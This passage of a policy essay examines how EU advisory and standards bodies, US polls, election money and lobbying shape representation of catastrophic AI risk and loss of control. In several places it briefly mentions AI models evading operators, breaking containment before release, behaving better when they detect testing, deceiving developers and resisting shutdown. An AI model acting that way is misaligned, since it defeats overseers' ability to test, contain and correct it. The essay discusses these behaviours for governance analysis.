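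In explaining the March change, the experts accepted that the optional risks were serious but said they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws" (quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, 2025). The other laws included the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms.

This argument has some merit. If a hiring program unlawfully rejects a woman, she can already use equality and data protection law, and the AI Act has separate rules for hiring systems. No comparable set of laws applies when a model evades its operators. The Act's definition of systemic risk also supports the argument, because it covers risks specific to the most capable models. Helping someone design a pathogen is such a risk, but discrimination is not, since even a small, crude program can discriminate.

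The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), whose European office employs the Advisory Forum's non-commercial co-chair, replied that existing laws do not adequately address the risks to rights that come from the models themselves. Suppose 5,000 small firms build hiring tools on one model, and the model marks applicants down for using a regional dialect. Each firm may have to answer for its own tool, but only the company that made the model can retrain it and fix the fault for all of them at once. The Act's definition also explicitly mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the experts could not treat such harm as outside the subject.

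In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, civil society organizations objected that the third draft also made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. CAIDP, an AI policy research group that belonged to three of the four working groups, thought the draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression organization Article 19 asked who would decide what was foreseeable, and expected it to be the companies.

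The published accounts identify two technology companies that asked for the demotion of discrimination and no safety group that did, so they don't support reading this as a contest that the AI safety groups won and the rights groups lost. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, two non-profits concerned with the risks of advanced AI, for contributing to a policy brief that calls for discrimination to go back on the list. Still, the rights groups had to fight for their subject's place on the list, while the applicant's subject kept its place through every draft.

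### Separate meetings for model providers

The companies that develop the models had their own workshops with the chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, which implies that a little over thirty companies were invited. The other 350 or so organizations could not attend and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, did not receive the minutes the organizers had promised them.

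In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, though they could react with emojis. This voting system puts specialists at a disadvantage. If twenty of the 350 organizations worked mainly on loss of control, a question from the applicant might have needed votes from copyright and privacy groups to reach the top ten.

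In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered in the group of several hundred, but they could also discuss the text with its drafters in a group of thirty, so they didn't depend on winning votes in the larger group.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. There were also practical reasons to include the providers. They know how their models behave in testing, and a voluntary code that none of them signed would have protected nobody. One civil society participant noticed that the need for their signatures also gave the providers leverage over the text, because the drafters had to concede enough to get them to sign.

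When the third draft came out, the European Commission partly addressed the demand for equal access. All plenary members could join the working group discussions, and the chairs planned to invite civil society and firms that build on the models to additional workshops. Van der Geest complained that the civil society workshop came at the end, when the organizers said only minor changes were still possible. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had again given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

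The two campaign groups also objected to the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. One consultancy, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft at the end of 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, thought such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view.

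Even critics disagree about how much problems in the drafting process harmed the final code. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* objects to a "closed-doors process" with industry but calls the final text a significant step. Torchio and Goodger think the Commission mostly managed the drafting skilfully, although experts in the working groups reported a marked loss of openness around the time of the third draft.

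### What the final Code asks of companies

Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice whose models pose systemic risks must bring in external evaluators, unless the models are similarly safe to ones that already comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), each provider must also allocate four responsibilities within the company: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The people given these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

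This makes dealing with loss of control part of named people's jobs, which it rarely is. They are company employees, so they can't represent the public. But a safety manager with a budget and a duty to report may prevent more harm than an outside adviser who attends two meetings a year.

The final version dropped some safeguards, including whistleblower protections. Companies also don't have to give regulators their full risk reports until they release a model. That timing may be tolerable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the harm begins at release, but a model can break out of its test environment months earlier. The AI Office has since had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about such containment breaches. Torchio and Goodger want companies to share interim reports before release and want the whistleblower protections restored.

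Industry pressure may explain why these safeguards were dropped, but the evidence is limited. An anonymous participant from an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, though far less than they resisted the copyright rules. When Torchio and Goodger wrote in September 2025, Meta was the only one of the largest companies to have refused to sign.

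### JTC 21 and the limits of its request

The drafters of the Code could address loss of control because their legal mandate included systemic risk. The request given to JTC 21 covers only the rules for high-risk AI systems in Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, so it largely excludes the systemic risks of general-purpose models.

The two subjects are related. A standard on human oversight can require that a doctor be able to overrule a diagnostic program, and a standard on robustness can make a program harder to manipulate. But neither standard would normally lead anyone to ask whether the large model underneath had tried to deceive its developers during training. The applicant could spend three years improving the oversight standard without addressing the question that brought her to the committee.

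One dispute on JTC 21 did matter for catastrophic harm, although nobody seems to have presented it that way. Large technology companies wanted the committee to base its quality management standard on ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission found that the ISO standard's notion of risk did not match the Act's. The ISO standard is concerned with risk to the organization that uses it, not to people's health, safety and rights, so an epidemic that killed a million people outside the company would count mainly through its effect on the company. An expert who worked on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let a company weigh "opportunity and profit" against measures that protect the public.

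The committee agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, but by late 2025 it had led to a separate European draft, EN 18286, which went out for public comment. People concerned about discrimination or catastrophes both gained from the argument, so a member with a narrow concern can benefit from a dispute over a general definition.

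ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the working group on risk management had set aside earlier contributions to a "risk catalogue", a list of specific dangers, so that it could finish the main standard sooner. It planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. The group had good reason to hurry, with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft. But the delay matters because companies would use the catalogue to find out which dangers to consider.

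### Participants' accounts of cost, time and secrecy

Members of JTC 21, which has held plenaries in Dublin, Bath, Turin and Copenhagen, usually pay their own travel and hotel costs. Many also work for organizations that must pay a membership fee to a national standards body. A multinational can easily afford these costs, but they may keep a small non-profit from attending.

Time is probably the greater obstacle. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation ETUC said that gathering her side's comments while also taking part in meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents, then had to work with people who had been writing standards for twenty years. If the applicant had a two-year grant, a nine-month wait would use up more than a third of it before she had read a draft.

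Working groups often begin without a draft and invite anyone to contribute. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explained why this helps large companies. A company with an internal AI policy can submit it as the first text, and everyone else then has to argue for changes. The closer the final standard stays to that policy, the less the company spends on complying.

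Members have described one company speaking through experts from several countries. Shrishak's account suggests that a company with offices across Europe sends its best people to the German and French committees, has colleagues repeat their points elsewhere, and settles the matter before the meeting starts. Sources also told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to speak in countries where they have no office. Other participants in a JTC 21 meeting hear a speaker's name and country, so they may not learn who is paying the speaker.

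The code of conduct makes it hard for members to expose this, and one non-profit expert felt unable even to discuss who was on the committee. Researchers face the same difficulty. Hennessy and Mügge interviewed ten people for their study, and most of those they approached would speak freely only off the record.

All these accounts come from a few dozen people at most, many of them anonymous, and satisfied members have less reason than frustrated ones to talk to a campaign group. But the accounts agree with earlier evidence, which makes them more believable. Galvagna (2023) had already reported in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that most experts saw prohibitive barriers to civil society on JTC 21, including the time required, the opaque process and the dominance of industry. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded on the record that large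 corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

The same civil society members also reported that they were active in the working groups and improving the protection of fundamental rights. Officials gave them some help. Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission had intervened in the AI work to an exceptional degree, joining working group discussions, especially those on difficult fundamental rights questions. A specialist in loss of control could expect less help of this kind on a committee whose instructions barely cover the subject.

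### Safety specialists in national delegations

AI safety organizations have nonetheless taken part. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen. The consumer, trade union and small-business organizations with Annex III status attended, as did 5Rights and Equinet. According to ETUC, representatives of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing the risks of advanced AI, attended as members of national delegations.

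Working through a national committee leads to a vote, which Annex III status does not. A safety specialist who persuades the committee can influence a country's position, though the committee may be full of industry engineers.

There is no public record of what SaferAI or similar groups have added to the drafts. Working drafts are confidential, and ETUC's newsletter lists who attended but not who proposed what, so nobody outside the committee can tell whether a sentence in the risk management standard came from a safety researcher.

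The public enquiry is also open to outsiders, and the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight was due to reach that stage in January 2026. If the applicant had only a month for JTC 21, she would have done best to spend it on that enquiry. She might also be welcome if she had technical skills, since Commission officials told the Copenhagen meeting that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused the long delays.

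### The Advisory Forum's first year

The Commission took nine months to choose the Advisory Forum's members. In April 2026, during that wait, more than 35 civil society organizations and researchers convened by ECNL called on the AI Office to prioritize setting up the Forum. The Forum first met on 19 June. It adopted its rules of procedure and elected its co-chairs on 16 November, about fourteen months after applications had closed. If the members' two-year terms began with the first meeting, five months of them had already passed.

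Officials kept working in the meantime. ECNL mentions the guidelines on prohibited and high-risk uses and the "AI Omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Among other changes, the Commission wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support were available. The Forum would have been an obvious place for companies and consumer groups to debate the proposed delay with each other.

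These files mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, so the delay probably hurt the rights groups more than it hurt anyone worried about loss of control. The Forum's earlier absence, when the Code's drafters were deciding which risks to make optional, may have mattered more to both. The Commission then had no formal stakeholder body under the Act to ask whether the ranking was acceptable.

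At the November meeting, the AI Office's staff presented their enforcement work, a planned law on children's online safety called the EU KIDS Act, and an action plan on cybersecurity. Members also discussed the automation of AI research, which had been one of the six systemic risks in the first draft of the Code. So the Forum did hear from officials about matters close to loss of control.

Members could choose between two topics, AI companions and AI agents. AI companions are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, and the main worries about them are dependence and harm to children. AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision. A discussion of agents could cover how to stop one that ignores instructions, or who pays when one books the wrong flight. In its account, the European Commission says that the groups shared their conclusions with the plenary, but it does not say what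 they were.

The chair and vice-chair of the Scientific Panel came to explain what the panel does. One week later, on 23 November, the panel took up loss of control at its own meeting. Scientists seem to be taking on the gravest risks, while stakeholders handle the ones that people already meet in daily life. This division may be efficient, but unless the AI Office also asks the Forum how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, that question is left to the panel, which has no mandate to answer it.

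### A joint statement from scientists and ethicists

On the day the Forum elected its co-chairs, two other groups that advise the Commission published a statement on AI. They were the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. Their members are chosen for their knowledge, and neither group has seats for industry, small firms or civil society.

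In a statement in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, two groups argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice for AI. They want the EU to keep its existing laws intact despite outside pressure and to enforce them. They would let low-risk uses develop faster but require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without depending on the companies that make them, and to learn from near misses as well as accidents.

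The "difficult to reverse" test is the most relevant of these to people who have no spokesperson. It closely resembles Dennis Thompson's idea that the living should preserve later citizens' control over their own decisions. A government that regrets using AI to sort tax returns can go back to clerks. But if AI systems have run the power grid, the army and the courts for twenty years, and nobody remembers how to do without them, later governments may be unable to go back.

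The statement also puts fundamental rights and democratic accountability alongside safety and security, without ranking them. Avoiding a ranking was easier for these advisers than for the Code's drafters. The advisers were not listing tests that companies would have to pay for, so they did not have to decide which danger a company could leave until last.

No lobby needed to ask for the statement, because the ethics group can work on its own initiative as well as at the Commission's request. It had already given advice on AI combined with neurotechnology in September. According to *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by DG Humana, an institute that writes on technology and human dignity, the Commission's news page described a joint statement by the two groups as unusual. In the rest of the title, DG Humana asks whose agency the advisers mean, which is a fair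 question for people whom no public elected. The Commission can ignore the advice, and three weeks is too short a time to judge whether it will.

### Why experts have been the way in

In these records, catastrophic risk has mostly come up through a legal text, an appointed expert or an official's agenda. Nobody seems to have raised it as the holder of a seat reserved for a stakeholder category. The same is true at the United Nations, which published a comment by Bengio warning that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

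The advantage of this approach is competence. Before companies can comply with a requirement on "loss of control", someone has to turn the term into a set of tests. That person has to know, for example, how to check whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. A committee chosen for balance might not include anyone who does. JTC 21 has far more members than the Code had authors, yet Commission officials still found it short of expertise.

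Rights groups can object that technical knowledge does not entitle anyone to rank dangers. If a company has €10 million for evaluations, experts can estimate what it would learn by spending the money on biological misuse or on discrimination. But if biological misuse is very unlikely and could kill millions, while discrimination is nearly certain and would kill no one, the choice also depends on what people owe each other, and thirteen appointed experts have no special authority on that question.

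The experts could answer that the Parliament and the member states gave them a mandate by passing the Act. That supports putting loss of control on the list, since Recital 110 mentions it, but it is a weak defense of making discrimination optional, since the same recital mentions that too. The experts could add that nobody elected the rights groups either, but those groups were giving opinions while the experts wrote the text. In Saward's terms, the audience whose acceptance mattered most was the companies, which could refuse to sign.

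Relying on experts also makes the applicant's cause fragile, because the Commission picked these thirteen and could pick others next time. A concern that depends on who chairs a working group could disappear when the chair leaves. A consumer association still has a claim to be heard when officials change, because the law names consumers.

The experts may also have mattered less than they appear to. Large AI companies already had teams testing for biological misuse and loss of control, so a rule requiring such tests may have meant little extra work. Google and Microsoft pushed back on tests for discrimination, which would cover ordinary uses of their products. On this account, catastrophic risks stayed in the Code because companies had less reason to oppose including them. The lobby papers fit this explanation about as well as the one about expert influence.

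Four European cases can't settle the matter. The Commission set up or instructed all the bodies, and some people appear on more than one, as Nicolas Moës does on JTC 21 and the Scientific Panel. The bodies also had different legal tasks. JTC 21 might have produced a standard on loss of control if the Commission had asked for one, and a panel of scientists asked only about hiring software would have had little to say about loss of control. Timing also matters, because by November 2026 models had broken containment often enough that any advisory body was likely to discuss it, whoever its members were. The comparison also leaves out expert groups that never thought of catastrophic risk, because they left no statements about it.

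The next review of the Code, due by 2027, will provide better evidence than any of these cases. The Advisory Forum now exists and could give an opinion on which risks the Code should name, and companies will have paid for the tests for two years. If discrimination returns to the list and loss of control stays on it, stakeholders will have corrected the experts' ranking without displacing loss of control. If the Commission appoints chairs with other interests and loss of control drops off the list, the applicant will know how much depended on a few appointments.

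## Polls, funding and lobbying records: whether these risks still lack a constituency

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked US adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In the results, published as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Concern is widespread, but whether the risk has an organized constituency depends on what those people do about it and on who funds the groups that speak for them.

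### What Americans told pollsters

The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can be somewhat concerned, so the result doesn't mean three quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are a better guide to strong feeling. The poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised concern.

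The pollsters then asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent worried more about humans, and 33 per cent worried more about agents. Some of the 52 per cent may have been thinking of fraud or surveillance rather than engineered epidemics. Even so, the hypothetical applicant could claim less public backing than her colleague who works on misuse.

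*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 per cent thought too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans.

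Small changes in wording can shift such results considerably. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore compared five surveys from 2026 that worded the question differently. Each had between 1,320 and 3,488 randomly chosen respondents. Roser left out polls of people who sign up to answer questions, because these can be badly wrong. More people were negative than positive in all five. In the Ipsos survey, for example, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent "extremely good".

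Public concern isn't growing steadily, though. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was again 52 per cent in June 2026. Those three flat years give campaigners little reason to expect that each new model will bring them more worried supporters.

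The more extreme fear, that AI could end humanity, may be becoming partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov relies on volunteers, so these figures deserve less trust than Pew's. If the trend is real, a safety group could gain one party's support but lose its claim to speak for everyone.

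### Opinion in Europe

The applicant wants a seat in Brussels, where American polls will help her only a little. In 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked about AI, more adults had positive feelings than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). The two attitudes are compatible, since a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still worry about what the company will build next.

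In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in February 2025, more than 60 per cent of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively. Yet 84 per cent thought AI needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency in the workplace. *What does the public think about AI?*, a think tank review by GovAI of opinion research, finds that the evidence for Britain is mixed but may lean somewhat towards concern.

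These results concern work, privacy and general feelings, and they suggest that many Europeans want rules. They don't show how much economic growth Europeans would give up to reduce a small chance of permanent disaster, which is the kind of question the applicant would raise on the Advisory Forum.

### Why concern is not a constituency

Joining an organization, reading a draft standard or giving money every month takes more time or money than telling a pollster that you are worried, so Olson's argument applies to all three.

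Seventy-three per cent of US adults is roughly 195 million people. If one in a thousand of them gave $20 a year to an organization working on AI catastrophe, it would have 195,000 donors and $3.9 million a year, enough to keep a couple of dozen specialists on advisory bodies indefinitely. Losing its largest donor would barely affect its budget. Mass organizations for peace and the environment have raised money this way, so it is possible, but an organization would still have to find the donors and persuade them to give.

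Worried people also lack an obvious spokesperson. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent of respondents chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust makes it awkward for executives such as Dario Amodei, who has warned about extinction, to represent people who share that fear. On Wilson's account, such high concern and low trust should attract political entrepreneurs.

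### What moved votes in November 2026

In the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves at most about three in ten who put any other issue first.

Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, were the AI issue that clearly reached the ballot. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC poll in which only 3 per cent of voters called them the country's most important issue. But it and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both report exit polls in which they were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both findings can be true, because a voter who cares most about prices may still reject a candidate who welcomes a data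 centre next door. Opponents of data centres won nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on the subject.

This success fits Olson's theory well. People who live near a data centre can identify each other, meet in person, and see who hasn't turned up. According to Reason, voters worry most about electricity prices, which they see on a bill every month. Nobody has yet suffered from a loss of control over AI, so that risk has no comparable group of people who know they are affected and can organize.

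Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. This is weak evidence that those records caused their defeats. Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centres and were unpopular for many other reasons, so most who lost would probably have had such records anyway. Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, suggests that this happened because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres.

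Some of the anger may still help the applicant. European leaders hoped the result would make Washington more open to a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A new member of Congress who won by campaigning on electricity bills might also vote for safety tests out of general suspicion of AI companies, although that member's voters will be watching their electricity bills.

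### Election money on both sides

Wealthy people and companies put money into the same elections through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network Leading the Future began in August 2025 with funding from the president of OpenAI and some of the company's investors. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, started a few months later to counter it, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

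| Money in the 2026 US elections | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups, by late September | Over $180 million |
| Both AI networks' spending in the primaries | $50.7 million |
| Part of that spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future's spending on the general election, to 26 October | $7.4 million |
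| All groups' outside spending in the primaries | $777.4 million |
| All groups' outside spending on called general-election races | $3.2 billion |

The first figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), and the totals for all groups come from PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). The two AI networks accounted for about 6.5 per cent of outside spending in the primaries. Leading the Future accounted for about 0.2 per cent in the general election, although the count of its spending stops a week before election day. The group still had $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article.

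More than two fifths of the primary money went on Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI and was Leading the Future's first target. Bores lost in June but thought the spending had drawn attention to the issue. Afterwards the networks became much more careful and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. A campaign finance researcher at Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all".

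Voters learned little about AI from this spending. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The donors were buying goodwill from whoever won. A voter could have watched both without learning that the candidates might soon vote on how companies test dangerous models.

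The money also did not reliably win elections. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Senator Darlene Graham of South Carolina, who had received $4.5 million in AI money, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Across all issues, only 44 per cent of outside money in the general election backed a winner.

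A company that builds the most advanced AI systems helps to fund the applicant's side. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, the best-known American political network for regulating those systems, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The Campaign Legal Center's total of $180 million also includes Anthropic, so the whole sum should not be counted as money against safety rules. The applicant has a rich ally if she wants to make tests that Anthropic already runs mandatory, but she may have to raise money elsewhere if she wants Anthropic to stop training its next model.

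### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Election spending affects who holds office, but advisers on a standards committee are more likely to meet lobbyists, whose employers report lobbying spending separately. In US disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These sums cover every subject the companies lobbied on, including tax and privacy.

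In the EU, organizations that lobby report their yearly lobbying costs in the Transparency Register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the digital industry's entries in October 2025 and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. The total is a rough guide to AI lobbying because it isn't specific to AI and organizations estimate their own costs.

Suppose ten AI safety groups each spent €500,000 a year on lobbying in Brussels, enough for about five experienced people each. Their combined €5 million would be a little over 3 per cent of the industry's total lobbying spending. Even if only a fifth of the industry's money concerned AI, the safety groups would have just a sixth of that amount. They could still do well on a narrow question that most companies ignore, such as how to test whether a model resists shutdown, because all fifty people could work on it.

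Lobbying records miss some kinds of influence. In some countries, a company that pays an engineer to write standards doesn't have to report the salary as lobbying. A foundation that pays for a congressional adviser or a university institute usually doesn't report that as lobbying either. The records also miss the influence the Future of Life Institute gains by publishing Uuk's newsletter and a website on the AI Act that officials, journalists and lawyers consult. Most of the content is neutral information, but it makes the institute's name familiar in Brussels before the institute asks for anything.

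### Donors and policy fellowships

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest funder of AI safety work for most of the field's history. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research alone. The Future of Life Institute has depended even more heavily on one donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin, who in 2021 gave it tokens that it valued at about $665 million.

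Donors have also paid for people who work inside government. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies working on AI. A fellow can be more useful to an office than a lobbyist because fellows attend internal meetings and help draft questions. Congress has long accepted fellows from scientific societies and companies under similar arrangements, and legislators are free to ignore a fellow's advice. But the arrangement lets a foundation influence which subjects an office has the staff to understand.

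This is an example of Walker's theory of patrons, on a larger scale than most of the groups he studied. A few donors have funded the salaries, institutes and training that 195 million worried people did not organize to provide.

### The claim that catastrophic risk has too much voice

Critics have argued since 2023 that these donors have overcorrected. Politico's report described fellows who drew lawmakers' attention from the harms AI already causes to far-off catastrophes. That year, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that talk of human extinction distracts from wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography. They said it also flatters the companies by making ordinary software look immensely powerful.

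The argument combines two claims, and someone can accept the first but reject the second. The first is that catastrophic risk gets more money and access than its supporters would otherwise have. The second is that time spent on catastrophic risk leaves less time for people whom AI is already harming.

The record supports the first part in some places, and a rights campaigner would have good reason to feel outspent. Buterin's single gift was worth more than the $500 million that ten American foundations pledged in October 2025 for five years of work on AI in areas such as labour, education and democracy. The chair of the EU's Scientific Panel came from a donor-funded institute on existential risk. Loss of control kept its place in every draft of the Code of Practice, but discrimination did not.

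The claim fails in other places. The foundations' pledge comes to $100 million a year, and Open Philanthropy's spending on technical research would have come to $96 million had it continued at the planned pace. These sums fund different kinds of work, and each cause has other donors, but the figures don't suggest that work on present harms lacks money. Consumer groups and trade unions have EU grants and named places in European standard-setting, which no AI safety group has. Both causes are small compared with the companies.

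There is some direct evidence on whether worry about catastrophe displaces worry about immediate harms. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, studied more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI threatening humanity became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and most people remained more concerned about the immediate harms. Eight in ten AP-NORC respondents also wanted the government to give priority to both human control of AI and protecting workers.

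Those results measure what people worry about, and people can worry about two things at once, but a committee's time is limited. If it spends four of its six hours on loss of control, two remain for everything else. The Code's drafters, for instance, did rank the risks. The critics are therefore more likely to be right about a particular agenda than about public opinion. Where minutes are published, readers can check by comparing the time spent on each item.

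The two causes also sometimes need the same thing, as they did in the fight over the definition of "risk" on JTC 21. Independent testing, whistleblower protection and public access to committee records would help people who worry about biased hiring as much as people who worry about epidemics.

### Older organizations take up the cause

Uuk reports that in November 2026 three European non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. They asked the EU to fully enforce its rules on advanced AI, including through fines and removal from the market where necessary, and to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their own models. All three groups specialize in AI or other emerging risks, and none has a mass membership, so the letter shows that Europe now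 has a professional safety lobby but not that the lobby has public support.

A lawsuit by Public Citizen and other non-profits is stronger evidence of wider support. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

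Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, had members and donors long before anyone funded AI safety. It lost the 1989 case over the food committee. Its *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* reports $517 million in corporate spending on the midterms months before election day, already 12 per cent more than in the whole 2024 cycle. AI catastrophe is now on the group's agenda alongside medicines, car safety and campaign finance, but the group would still exist if AI safety donors disappeared.

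The suit may fail. Private plaintiffs can use this California law only if they have lost money or property, which is hard to show for a disaster that hasn't happened. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this requirement by diverting its staff to counter the practice it is challenging, so the plaintiffs have an argument. A judge might also think legislators should settle a question this large. Even a failed suit could force the companies to explain in court why they keep building something their own leaders have called dangerous.

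### Which parts of the test these risks now pass

The earlier test for a missing constituency has three parts: whether a standing organization exists, whether it can pay for years of participation, and whether the advisory body's rules recognize it. Standing organizations now exist for both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The applicant's subject, which had no organizations a decade ago, now has specialist institutes in several countries, a lobby in Brussels and the support of at least one old consumer group.

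They pass the second part less securely because, although the money would cover many years of meetings, a few people control most of it and can change their minds or lose their fortunes.

Little has changed on the third part, because none of the European rules creates a separate legal category for the applicant's subject. Funding can't create one, but it can pay for people to enter through the existing categories.

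Dependence on a few donors weakens a group's claim to speak for the public, though it doesn't make the group's evidence false. If the applicant's institute takes a position most people dislike, they can't cancel a membership or vote out its board. She can partly make up for this by checking each demand against polls. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. She could tell the Advisory Forum that a large majority of Americans agree with her about independent standards, but if she asked for a halt, she would be speaking for a minority. She would need European polls before making either demand on behalf of Europeans.

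## Case studies of offices for future generations

People who haven't been born yet are even harder to organize than people who worry about AI, because they can't donate, vote or answer a pollster. A few states have nevertheless given them an official spokesperson. The hypothetical applicant also wants a recognized place for a concern that no stakeholder category covers, so what has happened to these offices is a fair guide to what she could expect.

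### Israel's commissioner, 2001–2006

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in March 2001 by amending the law on its own procedures. The idea came from Yosef Lapid, a member from a small liberal party. The bill's explanatory notes, reproduced in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), argue that politicians tend to leave long-term problems for another government to solve. The notes cite the Millennium Bug, a date fault in old software that programmers could have fixed cheaply years earlier.

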